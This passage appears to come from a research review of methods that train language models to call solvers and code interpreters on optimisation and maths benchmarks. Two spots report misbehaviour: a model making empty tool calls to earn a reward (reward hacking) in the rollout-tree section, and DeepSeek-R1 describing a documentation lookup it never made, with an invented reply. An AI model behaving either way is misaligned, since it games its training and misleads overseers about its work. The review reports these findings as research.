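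The next stage was reinforcement learning with a checklist-based reward. As the judge, Qwen3-4B used the question, the formulation, the solver's log and the correct value to answer questions about feasibility, correctness and robustness. The robustness questions include whether the right variables are whole numbers. With this checklist, the judge could in principle catch an omitted table limit that leaves the value at 1400, but it might miss it.

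The researchers tested on cleaned versions of the benchmarks, which are small. The percentages imply the following numbers of correct answers:

| Cleaned benchmark | Problems | o3 | Solver-Informed RL | DeepOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexOR | 28 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| IndustryOR | 46 | 22 | 21 | 24 |
| MAMO Complex | 161 | 106 | 102 | 108 |

DeepOR leads on all three, but by so few problems that any single lead could be chance. It also started from a newer model than Solver-Informed RL did. When both started from Qwen2.5-7B, DeepOR solved 103 of the MAMO Complex problems and Solver-Informed RL solved 102. The paper credits DeepOR's lead mainly to the training method, but on this benchmark most of it seems to come from the starting model. The long flowchart also added little to a simple one, since training on solutions with four fixed steps gave 106 right answers, two fewer than the full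 method.

A case study in the paper shows how hard formulations are to check by eye. The problem is to send as much data as possible through a network from one exchange to another. As printed, the program from the Solver-Informed RL model requires inflow minus outflow to equal the total at both the starting point and the destination. But inflow minus outflow always sums to zero over all the exchanges, so the total must be zero and no data can get through. The paper nevertheless reports that this program and DeepOR's reach the same optimum. Either the printed code contains a misprint, or the researchers overlooked a serious mistake in a program of about a dozen lines.

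Prompting a model to reason at length is a weak substitute for training it to do so. On *WirelessMathBench* (2025), a set of modelling problems from wireless communications, prompts to reason step by step gave most models only marginal gains and lowered some scores. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed well behind DeepSeek-R1 and o1, which were trained to reason at length.

### Filling in a ready-made solver call

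In *OR-Toolformer* (Zhang, Zhou and Liu, 2025), the model reads the question, extracts the numbers and fills in a request to an existing solver service instead of writing a program. The researchers generated 17,508 training problems by choosing the numbers first and having Gemini 2.0 Flash write a story around them. They kept only the examples in which the written request gave the same answer as the original numbers. Each example listed one suitable tool and three unsuitable ones, so the model also learned which solver to choose.

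The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has since been superseded. Training raised its accuracy from 8.3 to 80.1 per cent on MAMO Easy, but only from 7.6 to 14.7 per cent on MAMO Complex and from 3.0 to 14.0 per cent on IndustryOR. The trained model correctly solved all the new travelling salesman problems it was tested on, which came from the same generator as the training data. On two problem types it had not seen in training, it scored 68 per cent (assignment) and 40 per cent (minimum-cost flow), compared with 62 and 4 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B without the special training.

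Ready-made calls avoid most coding errors, which helps a model this weak, but the request has to fit the tool. For example, a routing service that accepts only a table of distances cannot accept the rule that a tour must use exactly one of two roads. The low scores on the harder benchmarks suggest that extracting numbers is the easy part of modelling, though an 8-billion-parameter model might have done badly on those problems with any design.

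All three designs send every problem to a solver. They teach a model how to use the tool, but not when.

### An interpreter in the middle of the reasoning

A model with a code interpreter can choose at each step between text and code. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 38,000 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They allowed two interpreter calls per problem at first and four by the end. They excluded the interpreter's output from the training signal so that the model would not learn to imitate it.

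The trained model averaged about 52 per cent on five competition sets. Comparable models trained by reinforcement learning in text alone reached at most 39 per cent. But another model from the same family, without such training, went from 27 to 40 per cent when given an interpreter, so about half of the total gain came from having the tool.

To find out what code makes possible, Bai and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems they solved at least once. Models with code solved more than models without it on all four test sets. With enough attempts, the untrained model with code solved the most, ahead of the trained one. The training therefore made good solutions more likely on a single attempt but did not add new ones, as the theorem Lin and Xu start from would predict. The trained model did much worse when the researchers switched the interpreter off,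 so a firm that trains a model this way has to keep the tool available.

Code helped very little on geometry problems, with or without training. Solving them depends mostly on setting up the figure correctly, and a program that computes from a wrong set-up returns a precise but wrong answer. Similarly, a solver cannot correct a wrong formulation of a modelling problem.

Bai and colleagues also checked whether the code ran in 960 attempts at American competition problems. Their counts imply that the answer was right in 49 per cent of the attempts where all the code ran, and in 26 per cent of those where some of it failed. They suggest that error messages help the model, since 39.4 per cent of the correct attempts contained code that failed. However, the last piece of code failed in 34.5 per cent of the correct attempts, so in most of the correct attempts with failed code, the model did not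 recover by fixing its program. It probably reached the answer in text.

Training can also target particular habits. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues added examples of checking, backtracking and working backwards in code to the training data. Accuracy improved for two of the three models but fell for Qwen3-8B, which they think was partly because the new training made words such as "wait" and "check" rarer in its reasoning.

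### Calls that please the reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the same models and problems in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, and found that models that already reason at length are harder to train. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy on AIME, in per cent, and its average number of calls during the reasoning.

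| Training | AIME 2024, accuracy / calls | AIME 2025, accuracy / calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 / 0 | 46.4 / 0 |
| Reinforcement learning in text | 69.2 / 0 | 61.5 / 0 |
| Tool offered in the prompt, reward for right answers | 71.3 / 0 | 61.3 / 0 |
| Extra reward for early calls | 70.6 / 10.1 | 63.9 / 8.1 |
| Imitation of solutions with inserted calls | 44.3 / 13.3 | 38.5 / 12.1 |
| DART, the paper's own method | 73.5 / 10.7 | 65.6 / 9.5 |

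When the prompt offered the tool, the model made no calls during its reasoning, because the prompt affected only the text written after the reasoning ended. Rewarding right answers could not reinforce tool calls during the reasoning, since there were none.

Lin and Xu's method of giving an extra reward for early calls produced plenty of calls, but many were nearly empty, often a few lines with a single print statement. The model had learned that a call earned the reward whether or not it did any work, a behavior known as reward hacking. This may also explain why Lin and Xu saw earlier and more frequent calls without a significant change in accuracy.

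The model that learned by imitation called the tool most often and had the lowest accuracy, below that of the untrained model. Its calls were rigid and either contributed little or misled the reasoning. The researchers attribute this to training on a small amount of unfamiliar text, which they think disturbed the model's existing skills.

DART avoids rewarding the call itself. It lets the model reason in text, finds points where the model is unsure how to continue, and inserts a short hint followed by the opening of a code block. The model then has to write code there. After the code runs, the model finishes the solution, and DART compares the branches. Each branch gets the score

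(r − r of all attempts) + (r − r of its parent)

where r is the share of right answers that follow from that point, and the parent is the partial solution from which the branch grew. Suppose 4 of 8 attempts at a problem are right. One partial solution has three endings: the original in text, which is wrong, and two with code, both right. Each code ending scores (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.67) = 0.83, and the text ending scores (0 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.67) = −1.17. A call that does no useful work gains nothing by this rule, because it does not make the right answer more likely.

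DART scored 21 points higher than the untrained model on AIME 2024, but reinforcement learning in text accounts for 17 of those points and tool calls for only about 4. With Qwen3-8B, DART's single-attempt accuracy was lower than that of the model trained with the extra reward for early calls (68.9 against 69.1 per cent on AIME 2024, and 57.6 against 61.1 per cent on AIME 2025).

### Saving tokens and raising accuracy

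In a second group of trained models, the main gain is shorter output. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (CoRT), Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning models waste effort by doing long calculations by hand before calling the interpreter and by rechecking its results by hand afterwards. The researchers went through 30 competition problems and inserted hints at those points, such as a reminder that Python's calculations need no second check. They kept any checks of the code's logic, which is more likely to be wrong than the calculations.

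Training on those 30 solutions barely changed the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model, from 77.5 to 77.8 per cent, but cut its token use by about 30 per cent. Adding 800 more solutions, chosen automatically, raised accuracy to 81.3 per cent. A simpler recipe, which inserted one general hint at the start and left the rest to the model, reached 81.8 per cent with longer solutions, so the careful hints mostly reduced token use.

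The table compares trained tool users with models that work in text.

| Tool user | Text model | Accuracy, tool / text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 7B | Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 34.4 / 44.7 | 1,726 tokens instead of 13,831 |
| Bai and colleagues, 7B | Qwen3-8B, limited to 10,000 tokens | 34.4 / 33.0 | 1,726 tokens instead of 9,705 |
| CoRT, 32B, 30 examples | Its starting model | 77.8 / 77.5 | About 30% fewer tokens |
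| CoRT, 1.5B, after reinforcement learning | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 56.4 / 56.3 | Up to about 50% fewer tokens than text reasoning |
| DART, 4B, AIME 2024 | Same model trained in text | 73.5 / 69.2 | 10.7 calls instead of none |

Only DART is clearly more accurate than a text-only model with comparable training, but it needs extra tool calls to achieve this. The other tool-using models have similar or lower accuracy but generate much less text. All of these models are small or have since been superseded.

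Another way to reduce tool calls is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. The penalty has to be small for DART, which gains 4.3 points with 10.7 calls, or 0.4 points per call. If a right answer earns 1 and the penalty is more than 0.004 per call, the text-only model gets the higher average reward, and training would push the model to stop calling. On the hardest network-flow problems in OPT-Engine, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3.2 never succeeded in text and always succeeded with a solver, so a single call was worth the whole reward. A penalty set for planning problems like these could remove useful calls from competition mathematics, though one small enough for school competitions would do no harm in planning.

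### A model that seldom looked things up

A model cannot benefit from a tool if it wrongly judges the tool unnecessary. Zhang (2025) found this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling*, an undergraduate dissertation on supply-chain problems. The model had to write programs for COPT, a commercial solver, and 65.7 per cent of its coding errors were references to functions or properties that do not exist. A typical error was using a command named "update", which Gurobi's library has but COPT's does not.

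Zhang therefore gave the model a tool that looks up COPT's documentation, which should have removed this kind of error. DeepSeek-R1 rarely used the tool, and prompting it to use the tool more often made no significant difference. Its output sometimes described a call it had not made, with an invented reply. When it did use the tool, it often looked up the same few functions and skipped others that its program needed.

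With the tool, accuracy fell from 78.8 to 46.1 per cent on NL4Opt and from 72.1 to 35.9 on MAMO Easy, but hardly changed on IndustryOR. The figures with the tool come from a random tenth of each benchmark (ten problems for IndustryOR), while those without it come from the full sets. Because sampling was repeated, chance alone is unlikely to explain the two large falls. The documentation can't be the main cause, since the model seldom read it. The change of prompt and format is a more likely cause, as in the experiments where an unused tool lowered accuracy, but Zhang did not test this.

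### What a router can know in advance

A router is a program that picks a route for each problem before the work starts. Its value depends on how often the two routes succeed on different problems. Let s be the share of problems that only the tool route solves, and t the share that only text solves. If the router sends a fraction h of the first group to the tool, and wrongly sends a fraction f of the second group there too, then

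gain over always reasoning in text = h × s − f × t

gain over always using the tool = (1 − f) × t − (1 − h) × s

In Lin and Xu's test of Qwen3-8B on very hard competition problems, s was 15.4 per cent and t was 1.8 per cent. Even a router that never misdirected a text problem would have to recognise more than 88 per cent of the tool problems to beat always using the tool. For Qwen3-4B with a calculator on school problems, s was 4.7 per cent and t was 38.0 per cent, so even a router that found every tool problem would have to misdirect fewer than 12.3 per cent of the text problems to beat always using plain text. Lin and Xu's shares come from many attempts at each problem, so they describe what a model can solve more than what it solves on one attempt. A fixed rule is hard to beat in both cases, and the first decision is which rule suits the model and the kind of problem.

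A router can usually read a problem's size from the question by counting cities or products. But the size at which reasoning in text fails depends on the problem type. In OPT-Engine, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in text at much smaller sizes on travelling salesman problems than on knapsack problems. It did better with a solver in every size band, so size was never a reason to prefer text for that model. Size matters for weaker models, such as the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which did better in text than with a solver only on small problems.

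Implicit content is much harder for a router to judge, because the question does not state the missing rule. A router that could list the unstated constraints would have done a good part of the modelling. *Teaching LLMs to Think Mathematically* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek performed worst on problems with implicit constraints or many interdependent variables. Worked examples in the prompt often did not help on those problems and sometimes made the results worse. A router could still use the type of question as a rough guide, since planning a trip or a staff rota is more likely to depend on unstated rules than a knapsack problem.

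A firm can measure how reliably a model writes solver code before deploying it, by testing it on a few dozen problems with known answers. The model's self-assessment is a poor guide, as DeepSeek-R1's neglect of the documentation shows. SOLVE, the PyraMathBench add-on that leaves easy arithmetic to the model, is the closest thing to a working router so far, but it handles single calculations, not whole planning problems.

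A system can also run the program first and switch to text or try again if the code crashes, so it does not have to predict which route to take. This would help an untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct a lot, since most of its solver programs did not run. It would do little for the 7B model trained with solver feedback, because only 3 to 12 per cent of its programs failed on the three hardest benchmarks. Most of that model's wrong answers come from programs that run, so neither the question nor the solver's output shows that it should have used text instead.
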